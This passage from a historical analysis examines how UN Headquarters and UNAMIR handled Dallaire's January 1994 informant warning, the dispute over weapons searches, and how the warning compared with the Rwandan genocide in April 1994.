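Riza stressed that the information came from one source and that Dallaire himself had raised the possibility of a set-up. The interviewer replied that the cable was "quite clear" and described "a kind of genocide". Riza said that Rwanda had had cycles of ethnic violence since the 1960s and that this looked like "nothing new". As he recalled it, the cable predicted killings within days, and he noted that no dramatic increase had followed for weeks. But Dallaire had given no date for an extermination, so the delay was not evidence against the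 informant.

Riza told Frontline that, in hindsight, he regretted not having taken the information to be true. But Headquarters could have authorised a search for evidence without believing everything the informant said, and having only one unconfirmed source was a reason to look for a second.

The interviewer also asked whether going to Habyarimana meant telling "exactly the person who was in on the conspiracy". Riza replied that Habyarimana "was assassinated so that the genocide could begin". Nobody could have known that in January, and investigators have still not settled who shot down his plane. Riza accepted that people in Habyarimana's camp were involved, but said the UN "could not have kept him in the dark" because he was the President, had signed the peace agreement and was responsible for carrying it out.

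The informant had said that President Habyarimana did not fully control his old party, which gave some support for treating him separately from the extremists. But Human Rights Watch reports that Lieutenant Nees, the Belgian intelligence officer, described a meeting on 5 November 1993, chaired by Habyarimana, at which participants decided to give grenades, machetes and other weapons to the Interahamwe. According to Nees, the aim was to kill Tutsi and other Rwandans. Headquarters was also repeating an approach that had produced nothing in December, when Habyarimana denied Jonah's allegation about planned killings.

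Assuming that President Habyarimana did not know was a useful diplomatic courtesy because it let him act without admitting guilt, but it also made denial easy. UNAMIR depended on consent and could hardly hide such information from him for long, but it did not have to tell him before checking whether the weapons existed.

### The approach to the President and his party

On 12 January Booh Booh and Dallaire briefed the Belgian, French and American heads of mission, who expressed serious concern and said they would consult their capitals. Riza said the ambassadors received copies of the cable, but Dallaire did not remember handing any out. He said he had worried about leaks because coded cables to New York sometimes appeared on the front page of *The New York Times* within a day.

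The French embassy reported to Paris the same day. According to Dobbs, it called the information "serious" and "plausible" and noted that it coincided with a sudden rise in political violence in Kigali. But because Twagiramungu was involved, the embassy did not rule out an attempt to discredit Habyarimana. Its assessment was close to Dallaire's own and is evidence that the warning could be taken seriously at the time.

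Booh Booh and Dallaire saw Habyarimana that afternoon. Booh Booh reported in MIR 95, on 13 January, that the President had seemed alarmed by the tone of the approach, denied knowing about the militia's activities and promised to investigate. Dallaire told Annan in a separate message that Habyarimana was "very scared" by the reports of arms caches. It is unclear from either account whether he was frightened by what he had learned or by how much the UN knew.

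They also complained about the demonstrations in Kigali on 8 January, four days before the meeting. Habyarimana said he had not known about those either. He apologised for any inappropriate behaviour towards UNAMIR staff and suggested that they take both matters to the MRND leadership.

Later that day Booh Booh and Dallaire met the MRND's president and national secretary, who denied that the party or its militia was involved. They urged the two men to investigate and report back, although the informant in Dallaire's cable had named the party's president as one of the two people he dealt with for money and supplies.

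Booh Booh wrote that the President and the party officials were bewildered by how specific UNAMIR's information was. The MRND's president "seemed unnerved" and had reportedly ordered a faster distribution of weapons. The passage the inquiry quotes does not identify the source of that report. If it was the informant, who was in contact with UNAMIR on both evenings, the report was as uncertain as the rest of his testimony. But it is plausible, because the MRND's president would have had good reason to empty any caches once he learned that the UN knew about them.

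Even so, Booh Booh judged the initiative "a good one". He thought it might force the accused parties "to decide on alternative ways of jeopardizing the peace process", which would change their methods but not their aim. The inquiry's summary of his report contains no objection to the orders, although Headquarters had invited the mission to raise major problems.

### The rifles in the party headquarters

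On the evening of 12 January, the informant took a Senegalese peacekeeper into the MRND's headquarters in Kigali and showed him canvas bags holding about 50 automatic rifles, and unopened boxes of ammunition. The next evening he led UNAMIR officers to three more places in and around the city. The largest store, of more than 100 automatic rifles, was near his home in the Kanombe district. Dobbs and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Genocide Fax* both describe these visits.

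UNAMIR now had its own evidence of illegal weapons, some of them in the building of the party whose leaders had denied everything that same day. The visits settled the most basic doubt about the informant, whether he could lead UNAMIR to weapons, but they did not confirm his claims about the 1,700 trained men or the purpose of the lists.

On 13 January, Captain Frank Claeys, one of Dallaire's intelligence officers, reported to him that the informant had offered to move some weapons from his home to the party building so that UNAMIR would find more if it searched there. The informant may have wanted to make sure that a raid would hurt the MRND. But if he was willing to add rifles to the building, he might also have put the first ones there. His offer therefore weakens the sighting of rifles there as evidence against the party, but not as evidence that the militia's trainer had access to well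 over 100 military rifles.

It is debatable whether the visits obeyed the orders. UNAMIR 74 had forbidden reconnaissance until Headquarters gave clear guidance. UNAMIR 100 then gave that guidance, but did not repeat the ban or expressly lift it. It refused the operation described in the seventh paragraph of Booh Booh's cable, and reconnaissance was the first stage of that operation, so on a strict reading reconnaissance remained forbidden.

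On a more generous reading, the ban had expired, and sending a peacekeeper to look at rifles was a way to check the information, not the start of a raid. Headquarters had told the mission to act only if it considered the information absolutely reliable. This reading seems fair for visits that involved no force. But the timing of the check was odd, because the first peacekeeper saw the rifles only after Booh Booh and Dallaire had taken the allegations to Habyarimana.

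It is also unclear how much New York learned. Claeys wrote to Dallaire, and the inquiry's account of MIR 95 does not mention that anyone had seen weapons. If Headquarters did not hear about the sighting that week, Riza and his colleagues continued to treat the matter as one man's word after UNAMIR had stronger evidence.

### The deadline and the telephone call

The 48 hours that Headquarters had given Habyarimana ran out on 14 January. That day Boutros-Ghali spoke to Booh Booh about the failure to form the transitional government and asked him to tell Habyarimana that each day of delay might cost the UN many thousands of dollars, because its troops had to remain available.

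Habyarimana telephoned Boutros-Ghali at 7.30 that evening. He said he needed the support of Booh Booh and the ambassadors to impose a solution on the parties. According to the note in the UN files, Boutros-Ghali assured him that the UN "trusted his leadership", but said it would have to withdraw unless there was progress. Habyarimana answered that a withdrawal would be a disaster for his country and promised to do his best. The inquiry's account of the note mentions neither the militia nor the weapons.

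The threat to withdraw may have worried Habyarimana, but it was a poor way to put pressure on the extremists, who, according to the informant, wanted the Belgian troops to leave. If Boutros-Ghali had not seen the cable, he could not have known that his threat was close to what part of the President's own camp wanted.

The Secretary-General's March progress report (United Nations, 1994) mentions several telephone calls to Habyarimana after 6 January and a letter on 27 January, in which he again expressed hope that the transitional government would soon take office. Habyarimana never told UNAMIR what he had done about the militia, as Booh Booh's cable of 2 February made clear. Headquarters did not carry out the warning in its order either. The Secretariat never formally took the informant's information to the Security Council, although Riza acknowledged that killings continued in the following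 weeks.

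## The dispute over weapons searches, January to March 1994

After Habyarimana failed to answer by his deadline, UNAMIR proposed a different plan to Headquarters in New York. In January Dallaire had intended to seize one cache with his own troops. Now he and Booh Booh wanted authority for a series of searches, which they called deterrent operations, in cooperation with the Rwandan forces. They asked on 2 February and again on 15 February, and each time Headquarters refused the next day.

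### The memorandum and the first request

Dallaire set out his case on 31 January in a long memorandum on the security situation. According to Dobbs, he wanted to show New York that raids on arms caches were within the mandate, and he relied on the clause of the Arusha Agreement about recovering weapons from civilians. He also warned that the Rwandan army and the RPF appeared to be preparing for new fighting, and reported that both wanted UNAMIR to do more to end the deadlock.

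Booh Booh's cable to Annan of 2 February, MIR 256, is a separate document from the memorandum. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum lists them with different authors, titles and reference numbers. They are easy to confuse because they contain similar warnings made two days apart, and because Dobbs goes straight from the memorandum to New York's answer of 3 February without mentioning the cable. Booh Booh may have sent the memorandum to New York with his cable, as he did with some of Dallaire's papers on 15 February.

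The cable mattered more than the memorandum because Booh Booh, the head of the mission, was now asking for the operations himself. In January he had passed on Dallaire's plan without arguing for it. The UN spokesman Fred Eckhard said in 1997 that officials had thought Dallaire was "champing at the bit" and had to be kept "on a leash". That view could explain why they distrusted a proposal from Dallaire alone, but he now had Booh Booh's support.

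According to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The "Genocide Fax"*, the two men called for "determined and selective" operations in cooperation with the Rwandan military. They also wanted a public information campaign, including a radio station run by UNAMIR, to show Rwandans that the mission was doing all it could. The United Nations inquiry recounts that if UNAMIR stayed on the defensive, they expected more assassinations, violent demonstrations and armed attacks on ethnic and political groups, and possibly attacks on the mission itself.

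The next day, in MIR 267, the mission reported that the Rwandan defence minister, Augustin Bizimana, had asked for help in cracking down on illegal weapons. Headquarters answered MIR 256 that same day, in UNAMIR 363, so it is unclear whether Riza and his colleagues had read about the minister's request by then. They told UNAMIR that it "cannot take an active role" in recovering weapons and should keep to a "monitoring function", which meant it could watch Rwandan forces search for weapons but not join them.

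On 15 February Booh Booh and Dallaire tried again in MIR 353. They reported that the government's security leaders had changed their attitude significantly since the previous week and had made specific requests for help in recovering arms and grenades. In his reply, UNAMIR 479, Annan told the mission to keep to its mandate. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the reply did not address the radio station.

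Fear of another Somalia does not easily explain that omission, since broadcasting needed no raids and put few soldiers at risk. Ordinary Rwandans knew little about the peace agreement. Venuste Nshimiyimana, a former UN press officer in Kigali, told the 2014 conference in The Hague that this lack of information had given Hutu extremists "a very fertile field".

By the time of the second request, UNAMIR had also lost the informant who was its guide to the caches. He told his contacts on 10 February that the Interahamwe was sending him to Congo for training, and he disappeared soon afterwards.

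### The case for the searches

UNAMIR's legal argument began with the Rwandan parties' consent. According to the United Nations' *Rwanda*, an official account of the mission, the government and the RPF asked in June 1993 for a force that would help to search for weapons caches and disarm civilians. They then included these tasks in the Arusha Agreement. Searching for weapons would therefore impose nothing new on them. But the Agreement could not give the UN a task, so UNAMIR's authority to search had to come from resolution 872.

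In that resolution the UN Security Council (1993) told UNAMIR to "contribute to the security of the city of Kigali", including within the weapons-secure area. This instruction was the most important premise. Dallaire could argue that the city could not be secure while a militia was hiding military rifles in it, and that weapons hidden inside the area broke the rules the parties themselves had agreed to. The Arusha clause supported this reading because it showed that the parties regarded recovering weapons as part of security.

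The draft rules of engagement added less. Dallaire called them "Chapter VI Plus" and modelled them on the rules for the UN force in Cambodia. They provided for UNAMIR to act against ethnic and political crimes in support of the local authorities and the UN's civilian police, or by itself if neither was present. A joint search fits that description fairly well. But the rules could not give UNAMIR a new task, and Headquarters had never approved them. Riza said in The Hague that his department had discussed them "very, very intensively", so the lack of a formal reply was probably not an oversight.

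In February the minister responsible for the army asked UNAMIR to help search for weapons. The January raid would have been a surprise attack on an armed group linked to the President's party, but a joint search would not have been enforcement against the will of the Rwandan state. The whole mission was based on consent, and UNAMIR now appeared to have it for this task.

### The case against

Headquarters could point out that the Council had removed arms recovery from Boutros-Ghali's plan. The mandate begins "drawing from the Secretary-General's recommendations", which suggests that the Council chose some of his proposals and rejected others. A general phrase about security is hard to interpret as including a proposal the Council had rejected.

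Headquarters also relied on the words "established by the parties", which it read as leaving the control of weapons to the government and the RPF. When Riza read the mandate aloud to Frontline, he repeated "By the parties" for emphasis.

The other difficulty was that the resolution did not give UNAMIR police powers. UNAMIR was to investigate and report on incidents involving the gendarmerie (Rwanda's militarised national police) and other police. But searching houses for illegal weapons is ordinary police work, which remained the responsibility of the Rwandan authorities.

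### Which premise decides

The government's request largely resolves the objections about the parties and the police. If gendarmes searched a house while peacekeepers sealed off the street, Rwandan police would still be doing the police work, and one of the parties would be controlling weapons as it had promised. The other party, the RPF, was unlikely to object because it was already complaining that UNAMIR did too little about the violence.

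Whether UNAMIR could help with weapons searches depends on what the Security Council meant by leaving arms recovery out of the mandate. If the Council meant to forbid UNAMIR from taking part, a Rwandan request could not change that, because a host government cannot enlarge a mandate that the Council has limited. If the Council only declined to make arms recovery a regular task, UNAMIR could still help with particular searches as a way of contributing to security in Kigali.

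The wording of the resolution supports UNAMIR. The Council told the mission to "monitor" the cease-fire and security in the months before the elections, but to "contribute to" the security of Kigali. When Headquarters limited UNAMIR to monitoring, it treated "contribute to" as if it meant the same as "monitor". The history of the resolution, however, supports Headquarters, because the United States had specifically wanted to avoid having the UN disarm civilians.

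Riza told the conference in The Hague it was "very clear" that the mandate did not authorise even deterrent actions. Colin Keating, who had represented New Zealand on the Council, called the mandate's wording on weapons in Kigali ambiguous. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's report on the conference, he thought the Council should have been much more closely involved in deciding whether UNAMIR could use military power to maintain security.

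Keating's description seems fairer. UNAMIR had a somewhat better case for a joint search in Kigali at the government's request. Headquarters had the better case against a raid by UNAMIR alone, and a much better one against searches in the rest of the country, where the wording about Kigali did not apply. But Headquarters had the authority to choose between two reasonable readings, even where the Force Commander had the slightly stronger argument.

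The request strengthened UNAMIR's legal position but made the searches less likely to succeed. If Rwandan officials chose the targets, they could direct UNAMIR to weapons held by the opposition or RPF supporters and leave the Interahamwe alone. If UNAMIR chose them, it would have to tell its partners where it planned to search. Major Hock, a Belgian military intelligence analyst, noted in a report of 2 February that UNAMIR had to work with the gendarmerie, one section of which often had links with criminals.

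The minister's motives were also open to doubt. On 12 April the defence minister called on the radio for the elimination of the Tutsi, according to a chronology in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's briefing book for the conference. Nobody in New York could have known this in February, and UNAMIR 363 is not known to have raised the problem. Still, joint searches would have depended on people whom UNAMIR had no good reason to trust.

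### The argument about numbers

Riza objected on practical grounds, reading Booh Booh's cable of 15 February aloud to Frontline. Booh Booh had written that neither the army nor the gendarmerie had the resources to carry out cordon-and-search operations by themselves in Kigali, let alone elsewhere. In these operations, troops surround an area so that nobody can remove anything, then search it building by building. Riza put the army at 32,000 to 35,000 men, the gendarmerie at around 20,000 and UNAMIR at about 1,500. He said "We could not permit it," arguing that if the Rwandans could not do it, the UN could not take on the responsibility.

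In The Hague he gave higher numbers for both the army and UNAMIR, but by either set of figures the Rwandan forces were roughly twenty times larger or more. The comparison is less decisive than it seems, because Booh Booh was proposing that 1,500 peacekeepers help the Rwandan forces, not replace them. Most of the Rwandan soldiers were also of little use for the searches, because the parties had agreed to limit armed forces in Kigali.

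In *Reinforcement of the KWSA and terror tactics in Kigali*, a cable to Annan of 27 February about the weapons-secure area, Dallaire (1994) explained that even the gendarmerie needed the RPF's agreement to bring in more men, and he thought the RPF was unlikely to agree. The RPF feared that the government would use extra gendarmes to confine the RPF's battalion to the parliament complex instead of stopping the violence. The RPF had already accepted the peacekeepers' presence in the city, so they could contribute something that a larger Rwandan force could not.

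The objection was stronger against a long campaign of searches than against a few selected ones. Each search would take troops away from guard duty. A search that met resistance would also need reserves, and UNAMIR had almost none by the end of February.

### A mission losing the initiative

On 21 February assassins killed Félicien Gatabazi, the minister of public works and a leader of the opposition Social Democratic Party. Martin Bucyana, president of the CDR, an extremist Hutu party excluded from the transitional assembly, was killed the next day. The same day attackers ambushed an RPF convoy, and Dallaire counted the ambush as a direct attack on UNAMIR.

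Dallaire reported on 27 February that his troops in Kigali were overstretched. They were guarding politicians, UN buildings and the RPF's complex, and aid agencies had begun to ask for protection for their depots and convoys. This left too few soldiers to respond to emergencies. The gendarmerie was also exhausted and was using its two riot companies for routine tasks. Dallaire warned that UNAMIR would soon be unable to keep the weapons-secure area secure at all.

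Dallaire responded with a plan called Operation Boomerang. Two companies of Ghanaian soldiers would move from the demilitarised zone in the north to Kigali and take over guard duties, freeing experienced troops already in the city to form two mobile companies for patrols, checkpoints and rapid reaction. Dallaire told Annan that nothing would happen before 8 a.m. on 1 March, again giving New York notice and a short time to object.

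He called this a passive military option, and it did not include searches. He also hoped it would unsettle the government's hardliners. Some of them, he wrote, believed that the roughly 1,000 UN soldiers in the demilitarised zone would block an RPF attack, which let them delay the transitional government at little risk. Moving some of those soldiers away would make the hardliners worry about their northern front. The plan needed no change to the mandate, because Ghana had set no limits on where in Rwanda its battalion could serve.

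Dallaire was convinced that someone was directing the violence in Kigali. It had been intense one week and had almost stopped the next, which would be odd if the attacks were spontaneous. He wrote that the campaign seemed to be aimed partly at the RPF's side and also at members of its ethnic group, but he marked the ethnic targeting as unconfirmed.

According to the United Nations inquiry, UNAMIR told New York after the February killings that it had no conclusive evidence of an ethnic motive. But its own situation reports contained a good deal of evidence for one. The National Security Archive, which published the reports, notes that they describe attacks on Tutsi in several cities that month, with dozens of people dead and hundreds seeking refuge in churches. Another report mentioned rising machete sales.

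UNAMIR may have been thinking mainly of Gatabazi and Bucyana, Hutu politicians whose deaths could be explained by party rivalry. But its caution makes the refusals in New York easier to understand, because officials who read that the mission could not establish an ethnic motive had less reason to conclude that the informant's warning was coming true. Riza said that everyone, including Booh Booh, had believed the violence would subside once the parties formed a government.

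The mission's two leaders, Dallaire and Booh Booh, were also not working well together. Henry Anyidoho, the Ghanaian general who was Dallaire's deputy, recalled in The Hague that they "were not communicating properly". A Belgian foreign ministry cable of 25 February said that Booh Booh seemed to have lost his credibility locally. The two men still agreed that searches were needed, but a divided mission was in a poor position to press New York after it had refused to allow them.

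### Belgium asks for a stronger mandate

Belgium's foreign minister, Willy Claes, separately wrote to the UN in the first half of February and then visited Rwanda. He came back convinced that "a new bloodbath" was likely unless UNAMIR had a stronger mandate. Lode Willems, a senior aide to Claes, warned that the force could not maintain public order under its existing mandate and had a serious credibility problem. On 25 February Belgium asked for a broader mandate, firmer rules of engagement, or both.

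The UN Secretariat and the permanent members of the Council rejected the idea. The conference report groups their objections by type. The financial objection was that the United States had never wanted more than 500 men in UNAMIR. The military objection was that the UN would never have as much power as the Rwandan parties, so a stronger mandate would be dangerous. The political objection was that the UN would no longer be neutral if it used force.

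The military objection to Belgium's request for permission to take more risks carries less weight than it might have if another government had asked. Belgium had about 420 soldiers in Kigali, who would probably have led any difficult operation and faced much of the danger. The request's failure also suggests that the United States and others would very likely have refused to widen the mandate in February if Headquarters had taken Dallaire's requests to the Council.

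Firmer rules of engagement, however, did not need a vote. Hannay told the conference that the Council had never negotiated rules of engagement for a peacekeeping force and never could. If he was right, the Secretariat could have acted on that part of Belgium's request itself by approving Dallaire's draft, which it had held since November. Approval would not have settled the argument about searches, but it would have made clear to the troops in Kigali that they could use force to stop political and ethnic killings.

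### The threat to withdraw

The UN and the Western governments had ruled out searches and a stronger mandate, so they relied on diplomatic pressure. On 14 February the German, Belgian, French and American ambassadors urged Habyarimana to set up the transitional institutions. Three days later the Security Council issued a statement expressing concern about the delays and the worsening security in Kigali. It reminded the parties of their obligation to respect the weapons-secure area, and said that continued support for UNAMIR depended on their carrying out the Arusha Agreement.

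The day after Headquarters told UNAMIR not to help recover weapons, the Security Council asked the parties to respect the rules on weapons. One of those parties was the government, whose army was supplying the militia, according to the informant. The Council set no deadline and required no inspections, and the only penalty it raised was the possible loss of the peacekeepers.

The United States took the same approach. State Department records show that American officials expected the Rwandan factions to "assume their responsibilities" and hinted that the UN might otherwise withdraw the force. The threat required little of Washington and gave it a way out of a mission it had not much wanted. It might also have worked on Habyarimana, who had shown in January that he feared a withdrawal. Dallaire's report about the demilitarised zone suggests that some of the president's supporters valued the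 peacekeepers as protection against the RPF.

But the threat applied to everyone, not only to those who were blocking the agreement. As in January, it did not frighten extremists who wanted the Belgians gone. The RPF had less and less to lose because, as Dallaire wrote, it was coming to see the UN as part of the problem. Opposition politicians and Tutsi civilians depended most on UNAMIR's protection, but they could not make Habyarimana or the extremists compromise. If anything, the threat gave opponents of the agreement a reason to keep obstructing it.

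Further attempts to install the government failed in late February and on 25 March. On 28 March foreign diplomats in Kigali declared that all authorised parties, including the CDR, should have seats in the transitional assembly. Dallaire, who had been out of the country, said he was "aghast". James Gasana, a former Rwandan defence minister, later defended including such groups in principle, arguing that those left out of a peace process will try to destabilise it. The RPF's chief negotiator, Patrick Mazimhaka, replied that the CDR had refused to negotiate with the RPF.

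UNAMIR's mandate was due to expire on 5 April. Boutros-Ghali recommended extending it by six months, with a review after two months, and adding 45 civilian police. Cables from the Czech mission to the UN, made available by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, describe the bargaining. France drafted a resolution with a three-month extension and a review after six weeks to put pressure on the parties. It also suggested postponing the extra police. The United States and Russia had wanted only two months. Nigeria, speaking for the non-aligned members of the Council, preferred six months and later offered a review after four weeks in return.

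On 5 April the Council adopted resolution 909, which extended UNAMIR's mandate by almost four months, to 29 July, with a review within six weeks. The conference chronology mistakenly gives six weeks as the length of the extension. During the final consultations the American delegation said that the review would not be routine, and that the United States would insist on ending UNAMIR unless there was a transitional government and progress towards peace.

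The Czech delegation reported that the time limits were the only point in dispute. Neither of its cables mentions weapons searches, the militia or Belgium's request for a stronger mandate.

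## April 1994: the warning compared with events

Missiles brought down Habyarimana's plane on the evening of 6 April, a day after the United States threatened to end UNAMIR. Within hours, soldiers and militiamen in Kigali were putting up roadblocks and killing Tutsi and opposition politicians. Riza told Frontline that officials in New York first took the crash for an accident and then treated the fighting as the breakdown of a cease-fire.

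### The first two weeks

Prime Minister Agathe Uwilingiyimana still led the old government because the transitional one had never taken office. On 7 April she planned to appeal for national unity on the radio, and Belgian peacekeepers came to escort her. According to the United Nations inquiry, they did not go with her when she fled over a wall into a compound for UN volunteers, and they surrendered their weapons to Rwandan soldiers. She was among several politicians killed that day by the Presidential Guard and other army units. Soldiers took ten of the Belgians to Camp Kigali, an army barracks, and killed them there. Dallaire passed the camp and saw Belgians on the ground, but could not get his Rwandan army driver to stop. Marchal, who commanded the Kigali sector, said he did not learn of the deaths until 10 p.m.

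Soldiers also killed Landoald Ndasingwa, the leader of the Liberal Party, along with his wife, children and mother. They took away Joseph Kavaruganda, the president of the Constitutional Court, and nobody saw him again. Twagiramungu, the prime minister-designate, reached safety at UNAMIR's headquarters.

Courts later convicted two officers over the Belgians' deaths. In 2007 a Brussels jury found Major Bernard Ntuyahaga guilty of having the peacekeepers seized and taken to the camp, but acquitted him of killing the prime minister, the Taipei Times (2007) reported. In 2008 ICTR trial judges held Colonel Théoneste Bagosora responsible for the deaths of the Belgians, the prime minister and several other politicians. They found that he was the highest authority in the defence ministry during those days, but he contested this finding on appeal.

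Belgium first considered sending more troops, but then withdrew its contingent and campaigned for the whole mission to leave. On 7 April its ambassador to the UN, Noterdaeme, reported sounding out Annan about sending a Belgian battalion separately from UNAMIR (*Rwanda. Entretien avec Secgen adjoint Kofi Annan*, 1994). He also warned Annan that public opinion at home would put unbearable pressure on the government if the killing of Belgians continued.

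The Belgian troops abandoned thousands of people who had taken refuge with them at the École Technique Officielle, a school in Kigali. The Interahamwe and soldiers, who had been waiting outside for days, then carried out a massacre. Bangladesh indicated afterward that it might also withdraw its troops. On 21 April the Security Council cut UNAMIR, which originally had 2,500 troops, to a minimal force. Riza found about 400 troops there in May.

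### The claims and the events

| Dallaire's cable, 11 January | April 1994 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers of the 8 January demonstrations planned to kill Belgian soldiers so that Belgium would withdraw | Soldiers killed ten Belgians, and Belgium withdrew | Same target and outcome; the killers' motive is unproven |
| They planned to assassinate opposition deputies at parliament | Soldiers killed the prime minister and other political leaders | Similar targets, different place and method |
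| They hoped to draw the RPF battalion into a fight and start a civil war | The battalion left its complex and fought the Presidential Guard, and the war resumed | Same outcome, different trigger |
| The informant suspected that the militia would exterminate the Tutsi of Kigali | Militiamen, soldiers and civilians killed Tutsi in Kigali and across the country | Matched, on a larger scale than the cable described |
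| The militia had hidden army rifles | Militiamen killed mainly with machetes and other simple weapons | UNAMIR saw hidden rifles in January; their later use is unknown |
| Violence might come on the day the new government was sworn in, or the day after | The government never took office; the killing began 85 days after the cable | Cannot be judged |

The first three claims described plans for 8 January, but they closely resemble what happened in April. The resemblance shows that the informant understood what extremists wanted and whom they saw as obstacles. It is weaker evidence of a single plan running from January to April, because anyone trying to wreck the Arusha Agreement had reason to attack its Rwandan supporters and the Belgians, who were UNAMIR's best-equipped troops. Radio propaganda had also been threatening the Belgians.

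The ICTR trial judges acquitted Bagosora and the other accused of conspiring to commit genocide before 7 April. They found that the prosecution had not proved an earlier conspiracy by these men, which leaves open whether there was one.

The killers also differed from those the cable had led UNAMIR to expect. Dallaire had written mainly about a party militia, although he mentioned plainclothes para-commandos among the demonstrators. On 7 April, according to Noterdaeme's telegram, Dallaire named the Presidential Guard and parts of the army as the main threat. These units killed the politicians and the Belgians in the first days. The Interahamwe played a larger part in killing Tutsi civilians.

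UNAMIR and Headquarters could have acted on the threat to the Belgians without raids, by reviewing how the Belgian troops moved around the city or planning for an attempt to drive them out. The Independent Inquiry (conclusions republished by ReliefWeb) found that the UN should have followed up the threat more clearly, both for the contingent's security and in discussions of UNAMIR's role.

The killing of Tutsi matched the informant's gravest suspicion but extended far beyond Kigali. UN officials in New York were slow to see this. On 8 April Riza told the Security Council that the demilitarised zone was tense but the rest of the country was calm, according to the British mission's telegram *Briefing of Iqbal Riza. Two french civilians killed* (UKMIS New York, 1994). United Nations news reported that the ICTR trial judges later found that soldiers and militiamen had carried out organised killings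 in Gisenyi, in the west, between 6 and 9 April.

The events of April cannot show whether the militia had registered every Tutsi in the capital, because Rwandan identity cards showed ethnicity and men at roadblocks did not need a register. The claim about killing 1,000 people in 20 minutes is equally hard to test because nobody measured the rate, although thousands of Tutsi did gather in schools, churches and stadiums that month. According to Dobbs, the ICTR also cautioned that the January information was not proved reliable just because several predictions came true.

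The only warning with a date depended on a government being sworn in. That never happened, so neither the quieter weeks nor the mass killing in April shows whether the warning was right. The informant did not foresee the President's death, which set off the killing.

### Which weapons the killers used

The most detailed count covers a single prefecture, Kibuye in western Rwanda. Verwimp (2006), in *Machetes and Firearms*, analysed records collected there by the survivors' organisation IBUKA between 1996 and 1999, covering 59,050 Tutsi victims. The killers used machetes on 52.8 per cent of them, clubs on 16.6 per cent, guns on 14.7 per cent and grenades on 1.8 per cent. The rest were killed by other or unknown methods.

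Riza was therefore right that machetes and clubs caused most of the deaths, at least in Kibuye. But he understated the importance of firearms, which the killers used more often in large massacres than elsewhere. Verwimp counted an event as a massacre if at least 100 people died in one place in less than three days. Massacre victims were about 30 percentage points more likely than other victims to have been killed by gun or grenade, after he adjusted for age, occupation, home commune and other factors. In Gatwaro stadium, soldiers and militiamen fired into a trapped crowd until they ran out of ammunition.

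Between 20 and 25 per cent of victims in their early twenties were killed with firearms, compared with about 10 per cent of those in their late fifties. Verwimp concluded that the killers were short of ammunition and saved it for people who could fight back. If so, firearms also made some of the machete killings possible, because a crowd that could have resisted men with blades had much less chance against men with rifles.

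These figures do not show that the caches in Kigali mattered to the killing in Kibuye. The guns may have belonged to soldiers, police or local officials, and Verwimp did not trace them. Rural authorities also had their own supplies, which a raid in Kigali would not have seized. Human Rights Watch found that the commune of Ngoma, in the south, had 34 rifles for 18 policemen after a delivery in 1993. The commune also received 960 bullets, and another 144 six months later, although it had used only 15.

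There is no similar count for the capital. Dobbs writes that the vast majority of the murders at roadblocks involved machetes and other primitive weapons, not the automatic rifles that the militia had received earlier in the year. A man with a rifle could still have helped stop people at a roadblock and keep them from escaping, even if someone else did the killing.

### What a raid could have taken away

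A successful raid on 12 January would very probably not have prevented the genocide. The strongest reason is that the army had supplied the militia's rifles and would have had twelve weeks to replace them. The army units that killed the politicians and the Belgians had their own weapons. The Independent Inquiry also concluded that a cache of about 135 weapons was neither large enough nor of the right kind to determine the outcome.

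Dallaire's aim was more limited than preventing the slaughter. According to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, he wanted to "seize the initiative" from the hardliners. The Washington Times carried a report in 2004 that he had accused his superiors of blocking raids that could have prevented the slaughter, but the words about prevention are the reporter's.

Even so, the cache may have been a large part of what the militia had. A former Interahamwe leader, whose testimony from May 1997 appears in *Annexe 48* (2010), said that the defence ministry had given the MRND 800 weapons in 1993 and that the informant had sold 400 of them. If he was right and the militia had no other supply, 135 rifles would have been about a third of what remained. This is a rough estimate, because the witness had heard the total from the militia's president, Robert Kajuga, and gave a different number at one point in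 the interview. The January caches may also have come from later deliveries.

Replacing the rifles would also have taken time and exposed more people to discovery, particularly if UNAMIR had gone on to search other sites. But the organisers could have recovered from a single loss, so any lasting effect would have depended on further raids.

### How the organisers treated searches

The Independent Inquiry wrote that New York's instructions "certainly gave the signal" to extremists that UNAMIR would not act firmly against arms caches. This inference is reasonable, though the Inquiry's conclusions quote no organiser to support it. Even without reading the cables, the extremists could see that UNAMIR knew about the weapons, had complained to the President and the party, and had not seized them.

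A second former Interahamwe leader said that when UNAMIR was preparing to control weapons in Kigali, the MRND's president, Mathieu Ngirumpatse, called the militia's leaders to his law office and told them to have their local chiefs hide the weapons, because UNAMIR was accusing the party of arming the militia. The witness said the meeting lasted less than fifteen minutes. He could not date it, but placed it before the decision on the weapons-secure area, which the parties set up on 24 December.

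According to the same witness, UNAMIR had to ask the gendarmerie's chief of staff for permission before it searched anywhere. The witness claimed the chief of staff told Ngirumpatse, who then warned Kajuga. On one occasion Kajuga drove weapons out of the Remera district at night in his own car. Belgian peacekeepers arrived in the morning and found nothing. The witness said the militia escaped a search in the Gikondo district in the same way, and kept its weapons until the war resumed in April.

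He was a militia leader with reason to shift responsibility to his superiors, and he gave no dates for the searches. But if his account is broadly true, the organisers took the possibility of searches seriously well before the cable and went to some trouble to avoid losing weapons, which supports part of Dallaire's case. A successful raid would have shown them that they could no longer rely on being warned.

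Dallaire's January plan for a raid used only UNAMIR's own troops, so it had a better chance of surprise than the joint searches proposed in February. Telling Habyarimana first gave away much of that advantage.

A raid would also have differed from the warnings the President had already heard, because it would at least have taken the rifles away. The Inquiry found that Dallaire had complained to Habyarimana about weapons going to the President's supporters a week before the two men met on 12 January. Habyarimana said he knew nothing about it and would tell his supporters to stop if it was true. He gave much the same answer on 12 January.

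### Evidence for the Security Council

Captured rifles, especially from the MRND's headquarters, would have been harder to dismiss than one man's story. UNAMIR could have shown them to ambassadors and journalists, and UN Headquarters would have struggled to keep the matter from the Security Council. If the rifles had come from the army, they would also have contradicted the party's denials and raised questions about the government.

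Some evidence suggests that specific information could attract attention in New York. Boutros-Ghali reported in December that a "well-armed and reportedly ruthless group" was operating near the demilitarised zone, and on 5 January the American delegation asked for details. Dallaire replied to Headquarters the next day with an account of massacres in November that had killed 55 men, women and children. He said he had no definitive proof of who was responsible, but he firmly believed the killers were well organised and saw no reason why they could not strike again elsewhere. The Council did not strengthen the mandate in response.

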